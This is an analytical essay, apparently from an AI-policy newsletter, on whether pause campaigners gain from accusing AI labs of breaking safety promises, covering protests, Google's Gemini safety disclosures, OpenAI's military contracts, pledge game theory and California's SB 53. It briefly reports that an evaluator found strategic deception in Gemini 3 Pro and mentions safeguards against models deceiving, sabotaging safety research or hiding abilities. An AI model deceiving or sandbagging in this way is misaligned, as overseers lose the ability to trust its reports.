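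Hunger strikers attract coverage in the same way, though they suffer much more for it. None of the three in September 2025 accused a lab of breaching a particular policy, but *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered them. A San Francisco Standard reporter went to Howard Street and found that Trazzi had just stopped fasting on the advice of two doctors after he fainted. In 2026, Elliot Callender was open about using suffering this way. He told Tom's Hardware that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go on for more than 40 days.

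Arrests also win press coverage. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests in February 2025 at a protest for a permanent ban on AGI. In September 2026, a member of Pull the Plug climbed onto a chair at a London AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. According to Formosa Deportiva, the Washington Post covered it.

Campaigners can make a pause news if they are willing to go on hunger strike, face arrest or interrupt a conference, so the claim that it is too static to be news goes too far. But PauseAI does not permit direct action, and most of its members presumably don't want to join a hunger strike. A company's broken promise is valuable to such a group because it provides an event without anyone getting hurt or arrested.

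The letter about Google also led to more new information than the marches did. TIME, which had the story exclusively, got Google to say when UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reports on the marches mostly describe slogans, routes and the marchers' fears, and contain little new information about the labs. They do make the demand for a pause much plainer than the letter did. Hunter's photographs of the July march, for example, include a giant "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's headquarters.

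### Politicians and other prominent supporters

No other protest in the table won the support of nearly as many parliamentarians as the 63 who signed the letter. They came from so many parties that Google could not easily dismiss the complaint as the work of a fringe group or one side in politics. Before the summer of 2025, PauseAI had no prominent politicians associated with it in Britain, and Miller largely ran the British group alone.

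However, signing a letter, as 63 people did, takes much less commitment than giving up an evening. In October 2025, two months after the letter, PauseAI UK held a screening in the UK Parliament of Trazzi's documentary about SB-1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety. About two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five parliamentary staff came. Some of the signatories did later speak in a debate on AI safety, so for them the letter was more than a one-off gesture.

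We also don't know how many of them would have signed a letter calling for a pause, because PauseAI UK did not send them one. Signatories' statements suggest that some would have refused. PauseAI UK could easily have tested this by sending half the MPs one letter and half the other, although a campaign group has good reasons not to experiment on politicians whose help it needs.

The pause itself also attracted prominent supporters in 2026. In February, PauseAI held a public conference in the European Parliament, where Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the EU's AI law. In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced legislation to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Irreplaceable quotes Sanders, Senator Chris Murphy, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic on its page for the October walkout.

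Some of the most useful allies were people who had worked at the labs. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, both spoke at the San Francisco protest on the day of Anthropic's share sale. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that Kokotajlo described what recursive self-improvement would be: a swarm of AIs that write code, run experiments and train new AIs. Both speakers wanted to stop a kind of research and didn't need a broken promise to join the protest.

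A specific grievance was therefore a good way to reach politicians in 2025, when few of them had said anything about a pause. By late 2026, insiders' warnings and the hacking incident had made a pause easier to support in public, and the grievance probably mattered less.

Groups with more extreme positions might also make a modest letter look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate movement. They described a moderate group to all participants and varied the description of a more radical group in the same movement. People supported the moderate group more when the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, but radical aims alone did not have this effect.

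If the result carries over to AI, PauseAI UK's letter gained little from the existence of people who want AGI banned permanently. It might gain more from Stop AI's blockades, though these are much milder than the tactics in the experiments. The experiments measured support among ordinary people, not MPs. They did not test whether a complaint about a broken promise wins more support or coverage than a demand for a pause.

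### Campaigners from other causes

A specific complaint can attract people who have never thought about a pause, and a complaint about military AI is the obvious candidate. In research that Transformer saw before publication, the British organisation Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were more likely than any other issue to make people see AI as threatening. Turnout at the two protests outside OpenAI about the Pentagon gives a rough indication of how many people will protest over this issue.

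The first, in 2024, drew the three or four pro-Palestinian activists whom Mikhail Samin met there. The second came after a much bigger dispute, in which Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on contract language to prevent the use of Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and OpenAI took over as the American military's main AI supplier.

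Platformer reports that Reddit posts about quitting ChatGPT were getting tens of thousands of upvotes. But the protest, organised at short notice under the name QuitGPT, drew only about three dozen people, about as many as had protested the much less serious change to the usage policy two years earlier. The participants' concerns included water use, job losses, billionaires and human extinction, and Platformer's reporter left wondering whether they were a coalition at all.

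Many of the protesters in this backlash had stopped using ChatGPT, but most still used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude, Anthropic's model. One had been pushed towards Google's Gemini. This is a problem for pause advocates, because anger at one lab can send its customers to another, which does nothing to slow AI development and may reward a competitor that is working just as fast. The same could happen with any broken-promise charge that names a single company.

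QuitGPT nevertheless became a useful ally. Its members joined the march for a conditional pause later that month, and the group was part of the coalition behind the July march. David Krueger, a computer science professor who spoke at the protest about extinction, said he was interested in forming a "broad anti-AI coalition". In this case, people who had organised over a specific grievance went on to support a pause, or at least march beside people who demanded one.

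Pull the Plug came to the London march with a different background. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, founded it with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres that weekend, also supported the march. The marchers included illustrators who feared that AI was taking their work. One speaker, Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, barely mentioned AI.

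Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated technology news that week, and Transformer's reporter expected to hear about it in every conversation, but the marchers the reporter asked hadn't been following it. They had come with older, more general worries, and "slow down" was vague enough to cover them all. A current grievance that obsesses people who work on AI policy may mean nothing to the public, and the late publication of a model card is far more obscure than the Pentagon dispute.

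Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, took this approach much further. KQED describes it as a nonprofit founded by several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. It launched in August 2026 to turn anger about AI into federal legislation. Its 18 partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Only a few partners, such as Stop the AI Race and Evitable, focused mainly on AI, and PauseAI US was not a partner.

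Outside OpenAI, protesters held signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In Denver, protesters gathered at the Public Utilities Commission, and an organiser said they wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres (Denver7, *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). *From classrooms to State House* (Boston 25 News, 2026) quotes the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanding "educators, not ed-tech" and "schools, not screens".

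This breadth means that partners can share a big demand but want different things. Irreplaceable wanted a freeze so that the public and Congress could set rules, whereas PauseAI wants proof of safety first. Some partners might be satisfied by a law on data centres or on screens in classrooms and then leave, a problem critics usually associate with small asks.

Protesting over a specific grievance also makes crowds hard to interpret. The usual objection is that someone who attends because they want a pause is counted as a supporter of another cause. This happened in 2024 with OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. Samin found that many participants didn't know what the work was, but their presence added to the apparent opposition to it. A person who wants frontier development paused may be happy for OpenAI to help the Pentagon with cybersecurity, and may resent being part of a campaign against it.

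The objection also applies to counts of people at pause marches. When a newspaper reports that 300 people marched for a pause, the figure includes people who came because of water use or copyright. They chose to join a march with that demand, so it is reasonable to count them as sympathetic, but less reasonable to assume that all 300 marchers would support an international treaty on frontier AI.

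PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug for the London march, but many people were there for both, and nobody could see the whole crowd at once to count it. Organisers could reduce the confusion by asking people why they came, or at least by publishing each group's sign-ups separately.

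## Do labs change their conduct when accused?

Press coverage and allies matter to pause advocates partly because they may push the accused company to behave better. Google's safety reporting improved after the parliamentarians' letter, but it only partly met PauseAI's requests, and Google may have had other reasons for the change. OpenAI has done the opposite of what protesters asked in 2024 and now works far more closely with the American military.

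### The three requests to Google

Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling its commitments, which did not answer any of the three requests. Google's handling of its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, is a better test of whether its conduct changed. It released the model on 18 November 2025, less than twelve weeks after the letter.

PauseAI's first request was for a definition of "deployment" that counts a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro "in preview", but on the same day it opened the model to everyone in the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users. In April it had used the label "experimental" to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out with the model despite the "preview" label. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025),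 a longer account of the company's tests for severe risks, explains that it tests for dangerous abilities at "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", which on any ordinary reading includes a free preview.

So Google behaved as if it accepted PauseAI's definition, but it can still use the old excuse. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released that model only as an experimental one.

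The meaning of "release" became unclear again with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. Google first gave the model to selected cybersecurity defenders, because a model that finds security flaws can also help attackers. Google says in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* that it is taking part in the US government's voluntary process for "pre-release model access" while it gradually expands access. Outside organisations were therefore already using a model that Google did not yet consider released. PauseAI's definition would not settle this case, because it covers only models the public can use.

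The second request was for a timetable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) set out the company's earlier policy, which was to publish one detailed technical report per family of models, with the next due only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that policy, people could use a preview for months before they saw the full report. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google dates the model card to launch day, and it published the longer safety report the same month, while the model was still in preview.

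Google lists more than 20 Gemini model cards with dates after the letter. But most of those are the dates Google last updated the cards, so we can't tell from them how many cards appeared on time.

At least one release fell short. When Google launched Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, it held the product back for extra safety tests. Early in 2026 it released a much more capable version without publishing any safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google first made a statement that it had to correct, then said that the upgrade did not technically trigger its safety framework's requirements, but that it had run additional tests and would share them soon. Google's good record in November had depended on its own judgement about which releases counted. Under the timetable PauseAI wanted, anyone could have said that the Deep Think report was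 late.

Google has published more since then. Its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts 14 pages in Argon's model card and 217 in its safety report. He approves of the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also noticed that Google switched which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

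The third request was for the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google first named its private testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro when TIME was preparing its article on the letter. In November it volunteered the same names when it launched Gemini 3. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced that Google had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more". This is the clearest sign that the letter had an effect, since journalists had previously had to press Google for this information.

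However, Google did not connect these names to any findings. Its safety report refers only to "third party evaluator(s)". One set of evaluators sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Another found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's own experts considered severe harm from this very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at acting stealthily. Readers can't ask the evaluators whether they agree, because the report doesn't say who they are. A review in Mowshowitz's newsletter credited Google with doing better than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but complained about the same omission.

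Google was vague about dates too. It says outsiders tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and that their findings informed its decision about whether the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. So at least some outside testing came early enough to affect that decision, but Google does not say when the testing began or how long it lasted.

Labs can disclose more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI named UK AISI, its American counterpart and Microsoft's red team among the testers of GPT-5, listed the subjects each covered, and said that the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. Google makes no similar commitment. In *Frontier safety*, an overview of its approach, Google DeepMind undertakes to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it as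 much discretion as the Seoul text did.

### Why UK AISI saw Gemini 3 Pro early

PauseAI UK has pointed out that Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 3 Pro before release, a couple of months after the letter. It does not quite claim the credit. But the letter had complained about UK AISI in particular, and Google had just admitted that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did, so the change looks like a response. There are several other possible reasons for it:

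- **Google was returning to its usual practice.** Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been an exception that Google made in a hurry.
- **Google wanted a closer relationship with the British government.** It announced a wider research agreement with UK AISI on 11 December, about three weeks after it launched Gemini 3 Pro. The two sides had probably been negotiating for some time, and Google would not have wanted to annoy its partner in the middle of the talks.
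- **The rules were changing anyway.** Google published a new version of its safety framework on 22 September 2025, and the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models had begun to apply in August. Google must have started preparing for both before it received the letter.
- **Other people had complained first.** Journalists and policy experts had been criticising the missing report since April.

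I find the first explanation for the early access the most convincing, but it doesn't explain why Google began naming its testers, which it did only once TIME was asking about the letter. I guess that Google was already inclined to give UK AISI the next model, and that the letter made withholding it more embarrassing.

It would help to know when UK AISI received the models that Google released between the March launch and the parliamentarians' letter. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for example, is dated 1 August 2025. If UK AISI received that model before its release, Google had already corrected itself four weeks before the letter.

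### OpenAI's military work since 2024

In February 2024 the protesters wanted OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and refuse all military clients, but it did neither. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 OpenAI signed the agreement that made it the military's main AI supplier, hours after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Elmore had rightly feared that cybersecurity work would lead to more military work, but her protest did not prevent it.

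The reaction in 2026 was much stronger. On the evening of 28 February, people began chalking messages such as "Show the contract" outside OpenAI's headquarters. Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a single day and that Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app. It also reports that more than 900 OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Snappr News is a photo agency and gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as rough.

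OpenAI responded within days. According to Platformer, it had already tried once to reassure the public about its safeguards, and was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon again to add more limits on how the military could use its models, particularly for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI was not offering to give up the contract, so even if it had won every limit it sought, the protesters' 2024 demand would have been further from being met than when they made it.

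A renegotiation is also limited evidence that a lab has changed its conduct. We can't tell from a report that OpenAI asked for safeguards which ones the Pentagon accepted, or whether anyone outside the military could find out if it ignored them. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had first agreed to "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", and claimed that OpenAI cared mainly about placating its employees. He runs a competitor, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it was out of date. But the problem he describes is a general one, since a company under pressure will look for the smallest change that ends the pressure.

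The accusation of hypocrisy probably had some effect in 2026. Platformer's reporter thought the protesters were united by dislike of military uses that OpenAI "had once balked at", so people still held the old usage policy against the company two years after it had dropped the ban. But OpenAI's more immediate worries were that customers could replace ChatGPT with Claude in a few minutes and that employees with rare skills could leave for a competitor. The few dozen protesters in 2024 had neither kind of power. The comparison suggests that labs give way when an accusation spreads to people they depend on, and that it matters less whether the accusation concerns a broken promise.

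### How accusations could make labs promise less

A lab can avoid being accused of breaking promises by not making any. If labs respond to accusations this way, campaigners could improve one company's conduct and still end up with fewer commitments overall.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to promise a safety report with every new model. Making the promise gains the lab 10 in good publicity and goodwill from governments, even if it later breaks the promise. Keeping the promise uses up 6 in staff time and delay. Breaking it brings an expected penalty, which is the harm from being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a loss of 16 with a 50% chance of being caught is an expected penalty of 8. A lab that makes no promise gains and loses nothing, unless people blame it for its silence.

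| Invented case | Stay silent | Promise and keep | Promise and break | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping costs 6, penalty is 4 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Breaking the promise |
| Keeping costs 6, penalty is 8 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Keeping the promise |
| Keeping costs 12, penalty is 13 | 0 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 13 = −3 | Silence |
| The same, but silence draws blame worth 4 | −4 | −2 | −3 | Keeping the promise |

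The first two cases show how protesters hope accusations will work. When they raise the penalty for breaking the promise from 4 to 8, the lab does better by publishing its reports. In the third case, the lab says nothing because it would be worse off making the promise and keeping it, and even worse off breaking it. In the fourth, people also criticise the lab for saying nothing, so it does best to make the promise and keep it.

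More generally, let B be the benefit of promising, C the cost of keeping the promise, P the penalty for breaking it and S the blame for silence. The lab stays silent only when B + S is less than both C and P. If C is less than B + S, a higher penalty cannot silence the lab, because keeping the promise is still better than silence. A higher penalty can silence only a lab for which keeping the promise is worse than silence, and with a low penalty such a lab would have promised and then broken its word. In the third case, for example, a penalty of 4 would have made breaking the promise worth 6.

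In this simple model, accusations remove only the promises that labs were going to break, so I think the worry about silence is less serious than it first appears. An empty promise can mislead governments and the public, so losing it may be an improvement, although campaigners lose a text they could have quoted.

Unfair accusations change the result. Suppose that in the second case the promise is vague, so critics attack the lab even when it keeps its word, which lowers its payoff by 5. Keeping the promise is now worth 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, while breaking it is still worth 2. The lab does better by breaking the promise, since it will be criticised almost as much either way. A lab's incentive to keep its word depends on how much worse it is treated for breaking it. Campaigners who exaggerate a charge reduce this difference in treatment, so they have a practical reason to be accurate as well as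 a moral one.

Labs also have to make promises before they know how hard they will be to keep. The burden of publishing a report might rise from 6 today to 12 when a competitor is about to release a better model. A cautious lab may therefore make a vague promise instead of none. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warns that Google's approach may change over time, and that certain safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. A review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

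We can't conclude that accusations caused this vagueness, because Google was already using phrases such as "as appropriate" in Seoul. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is not good evidence either, since Karnofsky defended it mainly by citing competitors and the pressure on the company's own judgement. But since the letter, Google has behaved as the model predicts a careful company would. It discloses more than it has promised to, so it gets credit when it publishes, and critics have less to quote when it doesn't, as with Deep Think.

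The fourth case also implies that campaigners should criticise labs that promise little. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, made this point when he asked about the missing Deep Think report. He thought there were "really bad incentives" if companies that do nothing escape scrutiny while those that disclose risks face it, though he considered scrutiny of the latter appropriate. Calvin was criticising Google for saying too little, but PauseAI UK's critics could have used the same argument in Google's defence, because xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report.

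Silence is harder to protest than a broken promise, because campaigners have no signed text to quote and no dated event to respond to. They could create an event by sending every lab the same questions with the same deadline and publishing the replies, with a blank space for each company that refuses. Comparisons such as the Future of Life Institute's also make it easier to see which labs say nothing. These tactics may still fail against a company with no reputation for caution, since its customers never expected much of it and S may be close to zero.

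### How animal-welfare groups follow up on pledges

Animal-welfare groups have much more practice than pause advocates at holding companies to their promises. They campaign against a food company until it pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year, then call off the campaign. They publish progress reports as the deadline approaches and campaign again against companies that miss it. Many of these campaigners would like people to stop farming animals altogether, so for them the cage-free pledge is a small step toward that goal.

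The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of groups that run such campaigns, has reported that companies fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges whose deadlines had passed. That is a high rate for mostly voluntary promises, but the coalition is measuring its own success and relies heavily on what companies report about themselves.

The US Department of Agriculture counts hens instead of pledges, and its figures look worse for the companies. About 40% of American laying hens were cage-free in 2024, well short of what companies would have needed to keep all their American pledges. This figure and the coalition's can both be right. The coalition counts companies around the world and gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a large supermarket chain, and many large American grocers had set deadlines of 2025 or later. State laws that ban cages, rather than pledges, account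 for some of the cage-free hens.

Pause advocates can't expect labs to keep nine in ten of their promises just because food companies did. An egg pledge has a date and a fairly simple standard, and an inspector can visit a barn to see whether it has cages. Shoppers can check too, by reading the carton or, in the European Union, the code on the shell that shows how the hen was kept. The eggs in a jar of mayonnaise are harder to check, but the buyer can at least ask which farm supplied them.

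Outsiders can easily check whether a lab has published a model card, but not the testing behind it. Google says that outside testers evaluated an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and that the final version was not materially more capable. That may well be true, but readers can't verify it.

PauseAI's three requests would have made Google's commitments more like a cage-free pledge, with a clear standard, a date, and named outsiders who could contradict the company. Animal-welfare groups can ask for these things before they agree to end a campaign. PauseAI asked more than a year after Google signed in Seoul, when the group had much less to offer in return. Protesters who want a chief executive to promise a conditional pause are in a better position because nobody has written that promise yet, so they can still insist that it specify which labs must stop, by what date, and who will check.

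## Does the strategy help or hinder binding law?

Most pause advocates ultimately want a law, because even when campaigners word a promise well, they have to trust the company to keep it. PauseAI expects each documented breach to help by showing legislators that companies will not restrain themselves unless forced to.

The worry about implied endorsement leads to the opposite prediction. If protesters complain only that Google ignored its own rules, a minister may conclude that the rules are fine and Google only needs to follow them. Once Google publishes the missing report, the minister considers the matter closed, and support for a law is lower than if nobody had complained.

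### Experiments on companies' own rules

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent stricter public rules by adopting modest rules of their own. They ran experiments on voters, government officials and political activists, whom they reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. The experiments concerned voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms agree to limit the damage they do. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much tougher government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

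This should worry pause advocates, because the programmes also swayed officials and activists, who presumably know more about regulation than most voters do. Most of the best-known labs signed the Seoul commitments, so the AI industry is fairly close to the condition under which the effect was strongest.

Malhotra and colleagues studied what happens when companies adopt voluntary rules, and the AI labs adopted theirs long before anyone protested about them. If those promises have already weakened demand for a law, news that a company broke one might restore some of that demand. The experiments are good evidence that voluntary commitments can hinder legislation, but much weaker evidence that complaining about a breach does.

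Another pair of studies, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that companies' announcements of new practices can increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. This is compatible with the findings of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about government rules much stricter than the companies' own, while the other team asked about laws that would make the companies' practices compulsory. By the same pattern, a voluntary safety report could increase support for compulsory safety reports and reduce support for a pause.

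Neither paper's abstract mentions a condition in which participants learned that companies had broken their rules. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of voters would support compulsory safety reports if the labs had promised nothing, but only 50% do once the labs have promised to publish reports voluntarily. News of a broken promise might raise support to 58%. If the company then publishes its report, the protest will have helped a little if support settles at 53%, but done harm if it drops to 45% because people feel that the system worked.

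Researchers could use a simple survey experiment to test how the strategy affects support for binding law. They would tell one group about a company's promise, a second group about the promise and the breach, and a third about the promise, the breach and the company's decision to correct it after a protest. They would then ask all three groups how much they support compulsory reports and a pause. Comparing the third group with the first would show how winning a small demand affects support for the pause that PauseAI wants.

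In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) mathematically model a firm, a regulator, and activists who can boycott the firm. Without a regulator, activists boycott to make the firm regulate itself, and the possibility that it will benefits those willing to keep up a costly boycott. With a regulator, this reverses. The firm regulates itself to prevent a law, and activists start and continue boycotts to make a law more likely.

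In the second situation, a concession serves the firm's purpose if it ends the case for a law. Activists who want legislation should therefore be wary of calling off their campaign when the firm offers one. However, PauseAI's campaign only loosely resembles the boycotts in the model, because a few dozen people holding a mock trial outside an office did Google very little harm. The ChatGPT cancellations of early 2026 are a closer match.

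### What followed in Westminster

PauseAI UK took its complaint directly to legislators, so Britain is a good place to look for an effect on the law. On 10 December 2025, a little over three months after the letter to Hassabis, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' alternative debating chamber. Joseph Miller says several MPs who had signed the letter spoke in the debate.

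Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the debate. Other speakers included Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, and Shockat Adam, another independent. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), Adam began by saying AI was here to stay and could do "incredible good". MPs can evidently join a debate on AI safety without sounding much like pause advocates.

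The Westminster Hall debate required a minister, Kanishka Narayan, to reply on the subject for the government. It could not change the law, because MPs cannot vote on the topic of such a debate.

Mohamed also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Amending a government bill makes sense for campaigners because the bill already has parliamentary time and ministers usually have to explain why they reject a change. But an independent MP has little chance of passing an amendment that the government opposes.

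The amendment evidently did not lead to a British law on AI safety. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords said that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", and asked when it would launch its consultation. By September the government had still not proposed a bill on frontier AI.

The letter may have helped to produce a debate. No law followed, but that doesn't show that the letter did any harm. The same peer attributed British reluctance to a fear of impeding growth, and said that people in Britain pointed to Europe, where regulation had damaged innovation. A government with that fear would hesitate to legislate whether or not it thought Google's promises were adequate. The peer also said that those now calling for action included the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5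 and the founders of Anthropic. Compared with their calls, a dispute about when UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like a fairly small influence.

British campaigners could also cite the Labour Party's promise, in its 2024 election manifesto, to introduce binding regulation on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. A campaign about this promise would avoid much of the problem with complaints about Google, because the government can keep the promise only by passing a law.

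### How a promise becomes enforceable

California has gone further than Britain. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making misleading statements about whether they are following it. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which is useful because outsiders can rarely see what happens during a lab's tests.

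SB 53 covers much of what PauseAI wanted from Google, though nothing suggests that PauseAI's campaign influenced it:

- **The meaning of deployment.** The law counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to someone else to use. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have tried to fit an "experimental" release into that exception, but it would have struggled to explain why an evaluation needed hundreds of millions of users.
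- **A timetable.** The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model.
- **Outside testers.** The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to name them or give the dates of their tests.

Under SB 53, a company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company therefore breaks the law if it violates its framework, but not if it openly weakens it, so Anthropic could withdraw its commitment to pause without breaking SB 53. Anthropic had also published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy. Other labs could likewise make cautious promises in a binding document and more impressive ones in a voluntary one.

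Several other laws can turn a company's statements into obligations:

| Law | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework, follow it and don't mislead people about it | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
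| AI Act, European Union | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, United States | Don't deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
| Unfair Competition Law, California | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Court orders; prosecutors can also seek $2,500 per violation |

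Labs that sign the voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act can follow it to show that they comply with the law. Signatories commit to producing a safety framework, a report on each model before it reaches the market and, in many cases, an outside evaluation. Most of this information goes to the European Commission's AI Office, so an official may be able to catch a breach that protesters would never hear about.

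In the late 1990s, when companies began to post privacy policies on their websites, the United States had no general law on consumer privacy. The FTC began to use the law against deception, treating a company that broke its own policy as having deceived its customers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order on privacy. A company can therefore face a large financial penalty for breaking a promise it wrote itself.

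By 2025 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Enforcing companies' own policies may have made such a law seem less urgent, though disputes about state laws and private lawsuits also held it up. Companies learned to write long, permissive policies that were hard to violate. This history is perhaps the most troubling evidence for the view that broken-promise charges can delay legislation, because enforcement worked well enough to last for decades.

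SB 53 partly addresses this problem. In 1998, a website operator could avoid the FTC's attention by promising nothing. A large AI developer in California must publish a framework that addresses the subjects the law lists, though it can still set a low standard for itself.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, tested the new law within weeks. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

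OpenAI had classified the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If it hadn't, it had broken its own framework, which had been illegal since January.

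OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

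Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

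OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but applied that classification anyway. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it decided that the model did not have enough of it. The cautious decision activated OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, but the less cautious one meant that it did not have to apply the safeguards in dispute. This inconsistency is suspicious but does not prove a violation, because OpenAI may have had much better evidence on one question than on the other.

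The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any finding on the complaint. A violation could have cost OpenAI millions of dollars, a small sum for a company of its size.

Even so, the law improved the argument. In 2025 Google could answer PauseAI with a general statement that it was honouring its commitments. OpenAI had to explain which words it relied on and why the model fell outside them, so its critics can now hold it to that interpretation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

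### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face hack

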